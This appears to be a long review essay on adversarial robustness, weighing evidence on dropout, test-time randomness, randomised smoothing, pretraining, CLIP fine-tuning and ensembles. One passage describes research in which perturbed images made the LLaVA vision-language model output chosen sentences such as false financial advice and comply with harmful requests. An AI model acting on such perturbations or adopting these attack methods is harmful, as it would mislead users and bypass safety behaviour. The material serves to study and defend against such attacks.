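A model can tolerate large random changes and still fail under a small change chosen to fool it. In the earlier linear example, with 784 weights of size 0.05 and a budget of ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation shifts the score by 3.92. If the signs of the perturbation are random instead, the standard deviation of the shift is 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, which is 28 times smaller. To flip the classification of an image with a score of 2, random noise would have to shift the score by more than 14 standard deviations, which practically never happens.

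The factor of 28 is √784, so it grows with the size of the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it would be about 55 if the weights were equal.

Dropout changes individual pixels much more than this noise does, but the changes still mostly cancel out in the model's score. Suppose 150 of the 784 pixels are ink, with a value of 1, and dropout removes each pixel with probability 0.5 and doubles the rest. Each ink pixel then changes by 1, ten times the attacker's limit per pixel, but the standard deviation of the shift in the score is only 0.61. A model can therefore learn to handle dropout at every training step without ever being exposed to the attacker's shift of 3.92.

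Random noise also does little to change the weights during training. For an image with a score of 2, random ±0.1 noise raises the average loss by about 0.001, while the worst perturbation of the same size raises it by 1.93. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that noise with a mean of zero has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so in many cases it has essentially no effect or even makes the example easier to classify. They described adversarial training as a search among the noisy copies of an image for the ones that are hard to classify.

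Ge and colleagues measured the same gap in deep networks. On MNIST, Gaussian noise with an ℓ2 length of 5 left more than 99% of predictions unchanged for most of the training methods they compared. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the shortest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, and against a network with standard training, its perturbations had an average length of 2.12.

It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow said that a defender who can train on attacks that are already fixed usually wins, and that the problem remains unsolved mainly because the defender moves first in practice. With dropout, the defender chooses a distribution of perturbations in advance, and the attacker then looks for perturbations outside it.

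### The evidence of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested random noise directly. As controls for adversarial training, they trained maxout networks on MNIST with one of two kinds of noise, either adding or subtracting ε at random for each pixel or drawing each change uniformly between −ε and ε. The networks remained about as vulnerable to FGSM as before:

| Training of the maxout network | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 | Average confidence when wrong |
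|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random ±ε noise | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

A related experiment used images of pure Gaussian noise, which a good classifier should not confidently assign to any digit. An ordinary maxout network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of them. Goodfellow and colleagues could train this error to zero without reducing accuracy on clean digits, but a single gradient-sign step applied to the noise brought the error back.

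"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives limited evidence for its claim that dropout does not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples. Its maxout networks were trained with dropout and still failed under FGSM, which shows that dropout does not make a network safe. But the claim needs a comparison between networks with and without dropout, which the paper does not report. Without one, we can't tell whether dropout reduced the vulnerability a little, left it unchanged or made it worse.

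### Comparisons with and without dropout

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) tested dropout in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network. Their baseline without dropout classified 89.8% of clean images correctly, 66.3% after an FGSM step of one pixel level out of 256, and 56.4% after a step of two. They trained similar networks at several dropout rates and attacked them with dropout either on or off at test time. These networks performed much like the baseline and were no more robust. FGSM is a weak attack, so a method that gives no visible protection against it is unlikely to do better against the stronger PGD.

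Ge and colleagues ran a more careful comparison with a stronger attack. For each of three datasets they trained 16 networks per method, with the same architecture and training parameters and different starting weights, and measured how far the Carlini–Wagner attack had to move an image. They also tested their own extension of dropout, random spiking, which replaces some outputs of the first convolutional layer with random values during training. A larger distance means a more robust network:

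| Mean ℓ2 distance needed | Standard training | Dropout | Random spiking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.12 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Dropout made the network easier to fool on MNIST, slightly harder to fool on Fashion-MNIST and no different on CIFAR-10. Unlike the 2014 error rates, this measure would show if a regulariser doubled the perturbation needed to fool the network. Random spiking did so on two of the three datasets, but it raised the error on clean CIFAR-10 images by about one percentage point. The gain is still small in absolute terms, because a distance of 0.32 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about one and a half steps on the 0–255 scale.

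Dropout might also have stopped attackers from developing attacks on a substitute network, because its random masks make separately trained networks less alike. Ge and colleagues tested this by making adversarial examples against eight substitutes at once and keeping those that also fooled most of a second group of networks. Of the nine kinds of network they compared, those with standard training and those with dropout were generally the most vulnerable.

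elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in the draft *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tested dropout in networks that detect intrusions in computer traffic. They trained networks with one to five hidden layers, either without dropout or with a dropout probability of 0.5, and attacked them with FGSM, PGD and a version of PGD that has no random start. Dropout hardly changed the share of successful attacks, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily, though the five-layer network did slightly better with dropout. They also found an advantage for rectified linear units, which they attribute to gradient masking, so the attacks probably understate how vulnerable these networks are. The traffic records had at most 123 features, far fewer than images have.

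These comparisons cover three kinds of attack and very different data, and none found a consistent benefit, though none used AutoAttack. Variants of dropout have done somewhat better. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) reports that its version, meant to make networks rely more on shape, improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 against small PGD perturbations but failed against large ones. Dropout may also be useful when added to adversarial training. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that adding it narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, and *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) found that its position in the network mattered.

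### Leaving the randomness on

Some defences keep dropout on at test time, so that the attacker cannot know which units will be dropped when the network classifies the image. Defensive dropout runs the network only once, while Monte Carlo dropout runs it several times with different units dropped and averages the predicted probabilities, which can be read as a rough form of Bayesian averaging.

Early papers reported large gains from using dropout at test time. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that a test-time dropout rate of 0.5 cut the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST from 100% to 13.89% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8%. *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses* (2020) reports that test-time dropout raised accuracy under PGD from 20% to 62.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 98% to 96%. In that experiment,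 the undefended network's accuracy was 23% under FGSM, only slightly higher than under PGD, which suggests that the PGD attack was weak.

These figures depend on how the attack handles the randomness. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, so the perturbed image may lie just across the decision boundary. If the network then draws a new dropout mask, the boundary shifts slightly and the image may be classified correctly again. An attacker can counter this by making the perturbation slightly larger and optimizing it against many masks at once.

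In 2017, Feinman and colleagues proposed detecting adversarial examples by measuring how much the network's outputs for an image change from one dropout mask to the next. If they change a lot, the system treats the image as suspicious. Carlini and Wagner tested this detector and nine others in the same year and bypassed all ten. The detector can fail because low variation shows only that the thinned networks agree, and a perturbation that fools the network under nearly every mask makes them agree on the wrong label.

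Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning, a defence that works like dropout but favours strongly active units. In each layer, it draws units at random with replacement, with probability proportional to the size of their outputs. It sets the outputs of undrawn units to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. For example, a unit with 1% of a layer's total activity has a 63% chance of being drawn at least once in 100 draws, so when it is drawn, the defence multiplies its output by the inverse of that probability, about 1.58. Because the defence mostly removes weak outputs, it can be added to a trained network with little loss of accuracy. Dhillon and colleagues justified the randomness with game theory, in which a player facing an informed opponent often does best by choosing at random.

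They did anticipate an attacker who averages the gradient over many random draws, and they used such an average in their FGSM tests. But most of their evaluation used single-step attacks, and they said iterative attacks on their defence were noisier and took much more computation. Athalye and colleagues ran iterative attacks on randomised defences anyway, estimating the average gradient at every step. Their experiments ran for between 100 and 10,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, their attack reduced the accuracy of a network with activation pruning to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

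Averaging the gradient over random draws works because the noise differs from draw to draw while the useful part stays the same. With k independent draws, the noise shrinks by a factor of √k. Test-time randomness of this kind therefore slows an attack but doesn't remove the average network's adversarial examples.

### Randomised smoothing

Noise at test time can give real protection when the defender can prove how little the attacker is able to change the average. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input, asks an ordinary classifier for a label, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

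R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change that answer. Here p_A is the probability of the most common label under the noise and p_B that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the certified radius is 1.16.

A perturbation of length d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The proof uses the fact that when d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes cannot change much, whatever the classifier. With two classes, the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. The perturbation then lowers the winning class's share of the votes from Φ(a) to Φ(a − d/σ), where a = Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the vote flips only when d reaches σa. The formula gives the same value when p_B = 1 − p_A.

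Because a linear classifier's boundary is flat, smoothing leaves its decisions unchanged, and the certified radius is the ℓ2 distance to that boundary. Smoothing can therefore help only where a network's boundary is irregular, by replacing it with an averaged one.

Unlike ordinary dropout, the certificate requires a classifier that is accurate on very noisy images. This usually means training it on them, and heavy noise hides detail that it needs. The certificate also requires the defender to estimate p_A by sampling. If ten noisy copies all receive the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A exceeds 0.501, which certifies a radius of 0.003σ. If 1,000 copies all do, the certified radius is about 2.46σ.

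The guarantee also bounds the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, which suits the usual image benchmarks poorly because they bound the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. To cover it with p_A = 0.99, the defender needs noise with σ of about 0.75, which is large for pixel values between 0 and 1.

If the random ±ε noise in the 2014 controls used the same ε = 0.25 as the attack, it was heavy, with a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel. But even a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99 has a certified ℓ2 radius of only 0.58, while the FGSM perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of up to 7. The controls show that training with noise does not protect against perturbations this large, up to twelve times the certified radius. They don't show whether it made the networks harder to fool with small ℓ2 perturbations, as random spiking did on two of three datasets.

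## Pretraining

Pretraining happens before a network learns its task, whereas dropout and noise are applied during that learning. In 2014, pretraining usually meant fitting a network to unlabelled inputs so that it learned what typical images look like before it was trained on labels. Today it usually means training a large model on a huge, general collection of ordinary images and reusing it for many tasks. Some researchers also pretrain on adversarial examples. The training objective then includes an attack, so this is not a generic regulariser, and its results have to be considered separately from those of pretraining on clean data.

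### Generative models and autoencoders

A classifier trained only on labels has to learn just enough to tell the classes apart. A generative model has to learn more, because it learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, and so it might become confident only on inputs that look real. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this idea with a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that learns to predict any part of its data, including the label, from the rest. They chose it because it classifies digits by its own inference procedure, which has gradients that an attacker can follow. Other generative models either lacked such gradients or needed a separate classifier to reach good accuracy, in which case an attack might fool only that classifier.

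The model misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST digits and 97.5% of digits altered by FGSM at ε = 0.25. The maxout network did better at the same ε, misclassifying 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that being generative is not enough to make a model resistant, but left open whether some other form of generative training might help.

This experiment tests generative training, but it doesn't use the trained model's weights to initialize a classifier. The 2014 paper reports no comparison between a pretrained classifier and the same classifier trained from scratch, although a deep Boltzmann machine fine-tuned with dropout was an obvious candidate. That model had reached 0.79% error on the same version of MNIST, which Goodfellow and colleagues cite as statistically indistinguishable from their own best result. They don't report attacking it.

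Szegedy and colleagues had come closer to a test of pretraining. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, with one layer of 400 units. They then froze this layer and trained a softmax classifier on its outputs. They needed a mean distortion of 0.086 per pixel to make the classifier wrong on every training image, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two ordinary sigmoid networks. The autoencoder's features therefore raised the required distortion by between a third and a half. The classifier also misclassified only 2% and 2.7% of the adversarial images made for the two sigmoid networks, while those networks misclassified 6.6% and 20.3% of each other's.

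The gain may not come from the autoencoder, because the networks differed in other ways. The sigmoid networks had two hidden layers instead of one, different numbers of units and slightly stronger weight decay in some layers, and none of their layers was frozen. The gain is also somewhat smaller than the 60% that stronger weight decay achieved for softmax regression.

Pretraining on a much larger dataset did not prevent adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues also attacked a network with about a billion parameters, pretrained without labels on about 10 million YouTube images. They trained a car detector on the network's final features, leaving those features unchanged, and found barely visible perturbations that made the detector miss cars it had recognised.

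### Large models trained on clean images

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, provides a much stronger test of scale. It has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained both on 400 million images with captions, so that the embeddings of an image and its own caption point in similar directions. CLIP can then classify images with no further training, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption tₖ for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the class k with the highest value of

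cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The captions stay fixed, so each class's score is an ordinary differentiable function of the image x, and an attacker can use PGD on it as on any other classifier.

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, found that imperceptible perturbations can greatly reduce CLIP's accuracy on new tasks. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, tested CLIP with a stronger attack, the first two attacks of AutoAttack, on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. CLIP classified 74.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly and averaged 73.1% on the other datasets. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, its accuracy fell to zero on every dataset except a set of sketches, where it was 0.1%. This budget is half the usual one for ImageNet and a quarter of the usual one for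 CIFAR-10.

CLIP's apparent advantage over XCiT-L12, a model built to withstand attacks, came from stopping a weak attack early. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) found CLIP more robust in a quick FGSM test, but the same experiment showed that CLIP's decision can change to the attacker's chosen class if the attack continues.

*Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* also found that CLIP resisted adversarial images made for other models, and suggested keeping its weights and gradients from attackers. Doing so helps little if the attacker has another model with the same encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues made adversarial images against OpenFlamingo and tested them on LLaVA, which combines the same CLIP image encoder with a different language model. On a standard measure of caption quality, LLaVA scored 25.5 on these images and 115.5 on clean ones.

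### Natural shifts are a different test

Claims that large pretrained models are "robust" often refer to changes that occur without an attacker, such as a new camera angle or a drawing in place of a photograph. CLIP handles such changes well. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of CLIP with 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet reaches 89.1% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of some of ImageNet's classes. It reaches 77.5% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and 61.0% on sketches. Under attack at 4/255, the same model has 0% accuracy on all of these datasets.

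The two results are compatible for the same reason that a network can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail under a tiny chosen perturbation. A sketch differs from a photograph in ways that don't depend on the model's gradient. Pretraining on varied images can teach a model to ignore many such differences but leave it sensitive to directions in pixel space along which real images hardly vary, and which only an attacker would look for. The choice of pretraining data matters a good deal even under natural shifts. OpenCLIP, a reproduction of CLIP trained on different images, scores only 46.5% on ImageNet-A, and Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's private dataset favours that benchmark.

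Pretraining can even add a weakness. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP was more vulnerable than standard classifiers to adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10. The lack of adversarial examples in CLIP's pretraining can't explain this difference, since standard training doesn't include them either. When the experimenters added misleading text to the images, CLIP's accuracy was 34.74 points lower on average than that of standard classifiers. The paper explains that CLIP had learned to respond to written words as well as to objects. The added text is plainly visible, so the 2014 claim, which concerns small perturbations, doesn't cover this attack.

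The weakness carries over to language models that receive images through CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output one of six exact sentences, including false financial advice and a link to a website, by perturbing 25 images for each sentence. All 150 attacks succeeded at a perturbation budget of 2/255. These attacks used 10,000 steps per image, and attacks with 500 steps succeeded much less often. They also used perturbed images to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. It complied with 12 of 40 requests when the image was clean, 24 at a budget of 16/255 and 36 at 64/255. LLaVA's language model had also been extensively pretrained on text, but this did not prevent these attacks.

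### Pretraining on adversarial examples

Pretraining has a very different effect when it includes adversarial examples. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) noted that large networks can correctly classify all their adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 training images but only 45.8% of perturbed test images. Other researchers had suggested that closing this gap would require many more images from the same task. Hendrycks and colleagues asked whether images from a different task could be used instead.

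They shrank ImageNet's photographs to the 32 × 32 pixels of CIFAR images and adversarially trained a wide residual network, a convolutional network with unusually many units per layer, to sort them into their 1,000 classes. They then replaced the task with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and continued adversarial training for just five passes through the data at a low learning rate. The networks without pretraining had 100 passes. All the robust accuracies below are for 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

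| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining, then adversarial tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Pretraining raised robust accuracy by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 points on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so measuring it alone would have missed this benefit.

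A stronger attack reduced the gain from pretraining but did not eliminate it. Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, attacked the pretrained CIFAR-10 model with 100 steps of PGD from 1,000 random starting points per image and reduced its accuracy to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 test images. The network trained from scratch scored 7.1 points lower against only the weaker attack, so the difference would probably be larger if both networks faced the same attack.

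ImageNet contains many of the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so pretraining might have helped only by showing the network more examples of those classes. To test this, Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from ImageNet and repeated the experiment with smaller networks. Robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points, so most of the benefit came from adversarial training on more natural images, whatever their class. They also froze all the pretrained weights except those of the final linear layer, which they trained adversarially on the new task. This gave 46.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly more than adversarial training of a whole network from scratch. A single linear layer can't make fragile features robust, so the features learned on ImageNet must already have been hard to perturb.

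Hendrycks and colleagues also tried pretraining without an attacker, and with an attacker that aimed for a particular wrong class rather than any wrong class. They say neither gave substantial robustness. Pretraining without an attacker is the most relevant control for the 2014 claim, since it changes only the pretraining, but they give no figures for it, so we can't tell whether it added nothing or a point or two.

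### Adding an attacker to CLIP afterwards

Adversarial training multiplies the computation needed for every training step. For a model as large as CLIP, starting from the published weights and adding a short period of adversarial training takes much less computation than adversarial training from scratch. Mao and colleagues did this with a method called TeCoA. They perturbed labelled images so that CLIP misclassified them, then adjusted the image encoder until each perturbed image again matched the caption of its own class, keeping the text encoder fixed. TeCoA raised average robust accuracy across ImageNet and 15 other datasets by more than 31 points over the original CLIP.

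Schlarmann and colleagues identified two drawbacks. TeCoA uses only the captions of the training classes, so it may distort the embeddings of images from other classes. It also depends only on the direction of an embedding, because a cosine ignores length, whereas models such as LLaVA use the length too. Their alternative, FARE, needs neither labels nor captions. It trains a new encoder φ to reduce

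max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂²

where φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, x a clean image and z its perturbed copy. The perturbed image should end up where the clean image was before. If the training succeeds, clean images keep their old embeddings as well, since x itself is one of the permitted values of z. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this also preserves CLIP's classifications approximately. When an image's embedding moves by a distance d, its cosine with any caption changes by at most 2d divided by the length of the longer embedding, old or new.

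They compared the methods after two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP's original training. The budget after each method's name is the one used in training:

| Image encoder | ImageNet clean | ImageNet at 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
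| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

Brief adversarial fine-tuning thus provided robustness that pretraining on 400 million clean images had not. This robustness carried over to datasets not used in the fine-tuning, but very unevenly. At 4/255, the stronger FARE model kept 74.4% accuracy on STL-10, which has ten broad classes much like those of CIFAR-10, but only 2.6% on a dataset whose classes are aircraft models. The averages slightly overstate robustness because one of the 13 datasets involves detecting tumours in tissue samples, and the FARE model scores 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% under attack. A model that always gave the same answer would score about as well, and no perturbation could change its answer. Without this dataset, FARE's robust average falls from 32.4% to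 about 31%.

Clean accuracy on the other datasets dropped by 6 to 19 points, and some of the loss was on the kind of data where pretraining had helped most. On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, Wang and colleagues measured 70.8% accuracy for the original CLIP of this size, 23.7% after FARE and 19.8% after TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. Adversarial fine-tuning therefore made the model more robust to attacks but less robust to natural shifts.

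Much of the work since then tries to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) gives difficult adversarial examples more weight and uses a frozen copy of the original CLIP as a reference. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) tries to guide fine-tuning with better text than the standard captions made from class names. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends adversarial fine-tuning to CLIP's text encoder and reports higher accuracy on attacked text. It trains the two encoders separately and does not test an attacker who perturbs the image and the text together.

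Replacing the encoder also partly protects the language model behind it. Schlarmann and colleagues made 150 attempts to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, and none succeeded against an encoder fine-tuned at 4/255, even at a budget of 4/255. But at the larger budget of 16/255, Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded in 65.0% of attempts against LLaVA with the FARE encoder and 26.7% with the TeCoA encoder. The lower rate doesn't necessarily make TeCoA the better defence, because any output other than the exact target sentence counts as a failed attack, and Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA with the TeCoA encoder often produced captions unrelated to the image.

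### Adversarial pretraining at full scale

Wang and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset had caused the losses on clean data, so they trained against attacks from the start. Their model, ΔCLIP, learned to match images with captions while an attacker perturbed the images to make it choose wrong pairs. To limit computation, they trained mostly on small images with two attack steps, then on larger images with three steps and finally four. The model saw about 5.8 billion training samples, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 that rose to 8/255 in the last stage. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

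ΔCLIP classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. In the same evaluation, TeCoA and FARE classified 42.5% and 35.4% correctly under attack, although both had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. On photographs of car models, accuracy under attack was 88.0% for ΔCLIP and 12.7% for FARE. The original CLIP had zero accuracy under attack on both datasets.

These differences don't isolate the benefit of early adversarial training, because ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the fine-tuned models, takes larger images as input and was trained on a different and larger dataset that included computer-written captions. Wang and colleagues report no version of ΔCLIP trained on the same data without adversarial examples, or with them added only at the end. ΔCLIP also did poorly on satellite images, with 5.0% accuracy under attack and 37.8% clean accuracy, far below the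 original CLIP's 61.4%. Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy with two gradient attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, so other attacks could lower it.

One result suggests that the timing of adversarial training matters. Wang and colleagues also trained LLaVA to answer questions about perturbed images. With ΔCLIP as the encoder, this training raised LLaVA's accuracy on a standard set of questions about images from 41.1% to 52.4% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. With the original CLIP as the encoder, the same training ruined the model. Adversarial training at this late stage apparently works only if the encoder's features already withstand some perturbation, although TeCoA and FARE show that adversarial training can still make CLIP's own encoder robust after clean pretraining.

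### Where the gain comes from

The CIFAR-10 results of Hendrycks and colleagues separate the effects of adversarial training and pretraining fairly well. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 accounts for 45.8 of the 57.4 points of accuracy under attack. Pretraining added the other 11.6 points, but it was also adversarial and supplied over a million more images to attack. Extra images can help adversarial training even without a separate pretraining stage. When Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained without adversarial examples, they found no substantial benefit.

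Clean pretraining helps more indirectly. TeCoA and FARE need only two passes through ImageNet because CLIP's original training had already produced useful features, which adversarial training then makes harder to disturb. Two passes would hardly be enough to train a large image encoder from random weights, let alone one that recognises flowers and pets in other datasets under attack. Clean pretraining therefore benefits a defender, but only when the training objective that follows includes an attacker.

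The evidence supports the 2014 claim for pretraining on clean data, and CLIP supports it at a scale that nobody could have tested then. But pretraining may still help modestly. An accuracy of zero can hide a small improvement, as could the high error rates of 2014, and the autoencoder of Szegedy and colleagues did require larger perturbations. Measuring any improvement would require finding the smallest perturbation that fools each of two networks of the same design, one pretrained on clean data and one not.

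## Averaging the predictions of several models

An ensemble runs several trained models on the same input and averages their scores or their probabilities. On ordinary data the average usually beats its members, because the other models outvote a mistake that only one of them makes. If each network's adversarial examples came from its own quirks, the same vote should protect against an attacker. If the networks share their weak points, they will all vote for the wrong class together. (Averaging the models' weights instead gives a single network.)

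### What averaging cancels

The average of several linear models is another linear model, whose weights are the averages of the members' weights. An attacker who can change each input value by up to ε can shift its score by at most ε‖w̄‖₁, where w̄ is the averaged weight vector. This limit is never more than the average of the members' own limits, and it is lower only if some input's weight differs in sign between members. In an average of two models, a pixel with a weight of 0.05 in one and −0.05 in the other has no influence, while a pixel with the same weight in both keeps all its influence.

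Suppose twelve models each have 784 weights, and every weight is the sum of two parts. One part has size 0.04 and is the same in all twelve models, though its sign varies from pixel to pixel. The other is random and independent in each model, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Averaging the models divides the standard deviation of the random part by √12, to about 0.009, and leaves the shared part unchanged. At ε = 0.1, an attacker can shift the score of a single model by about 3.34 and the score of the average by about 3.14. Either shift is enough to change the label of an image with a score of 2. The perturbation that works against the average also shifts the score of each model by about 3.1, so it changes the label in all twelve.

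More models would hardly help, because averaging a thousand of them would almost eliminate the independent part but leave the shift at 3.14. If the models shared nothing and their weights were independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging twelve of them would cut the shift from about 3.1 to 0.9, and an image with a score of 2 would keep its label.

Models can also differ without cancelling each other's weaknesses. If one model uses only the left half of an image and another uses only the right half, none of their weights cancel when the models are averaged. An ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every pixel by up to ε, can shift both models' outputs at once, so the average is as easy to shift as each model alone.

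### Plain ensembles under attack

Goodfellow and colleagues tested averaging with twelve maxout networks on MNIST. Each network used a different random seed to set its starting weights, generate its dropout masks and select training examples at each step. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the digits when they used FGSM at ε = 0.25 against all of it, slightly more than the 89.4% for a single network. When they computed the perturbation from only one member, the ensemble still misclassified 87.9%. They concluded that ensembling gives only limited resistance to adversarial examples.

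The 87.9% error rate is more informative than the 91.1%. It comes from an attack designed against only one of the twelve networks. The other eleven could have outvoted that network, but they mostly failed too. An improvement might not show up in an error rate as close to the maximum as 91.1%. The networks also differed only in their random seeds, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from averaging more varied networks.

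Later tests used smaller budgets and attacks with several steps. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) attacked ordinary ensembles of 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of PGD. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one, an ensemble of three kept 23.4% accuracy and an ensemble of five kept 37.4%. Averaging seems to have helped, but part of the difference may only mean that a larger ensemble needs a longer attack, because ten steps later proved far too few against another of their ensembles.

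In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) combined ten networks that started from the same ImageNet pretraining. Against perturbations of 6/255 on CIFAR-10, their own voting rule gave 17 times the robust accuracy of ordinary averaging. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the robust accuracy of ordinary averaging must have been below 6%.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

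The ensemble of 2014 failed because adversarial examples transfer: a perturbation made for one model often fools others. How often this happens depends partly on the training data. In their experiment with separate halves of MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half and a third network on the other. When they enlarged the perturbations, the two networks trained on the same half misclassified 98% and 96% of each other's examples, compared with 22% to 50% between networks trained on different halves. The members of an ensemble normally learn from the same data, as did the two networks between which transfer was almost complete.

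Goodfellow and colleagues used linearity to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. In a nearly linear model, a perturbation raises the loss if it is large enough and points broadly the same way as the gradient. They traced a maxout network's scores along the FGSM direction and found that the wrong labels filled wide, continuous stretches. Regions this wide can easily overlap between models. This counts against an earlier guess by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are scattered like the rational numbers, because two networks would then rarely be wrong at exactly the same points.

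Models also tend to agree on which wrong class to choose. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that all networks resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the same data, and that this classifier's weights are stable because learning algorithms generalise. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to softmax regression, which is linear, and to a shallow RBF network, which is not:

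| Agreement with the maxout network's wrong class | Softmax regression | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| On all examples that fooled the maxout network | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Only where both models were wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because the first mostly reflects how often each model errs. The linear model agreed with the maxout network far more often than the RBF network did, as the hypothesis predicts. But the RBF network still reached 54.3% agreement, compared with the 11% expected if wrong classes were chosen at random among the nine. The RBF network also matched softmax regression's wrong class 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this that the RBF network has a strong linear component of its own. A simpler reason for such agreement is that some digits look alike. A damaged 4 resembles a 9 more than a 0, so quite different models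 could make the same mistake without being linear. The experiment doesn't control for this, and Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

### Features that are predictive but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) instead attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between models to the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argue that ordinary images contain patterns that predict the class well but can be reversed by a tiny perturbation. Networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, and different networks learn similar ones because the patterns exist in the data.

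They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With a label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for each input:

average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

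A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

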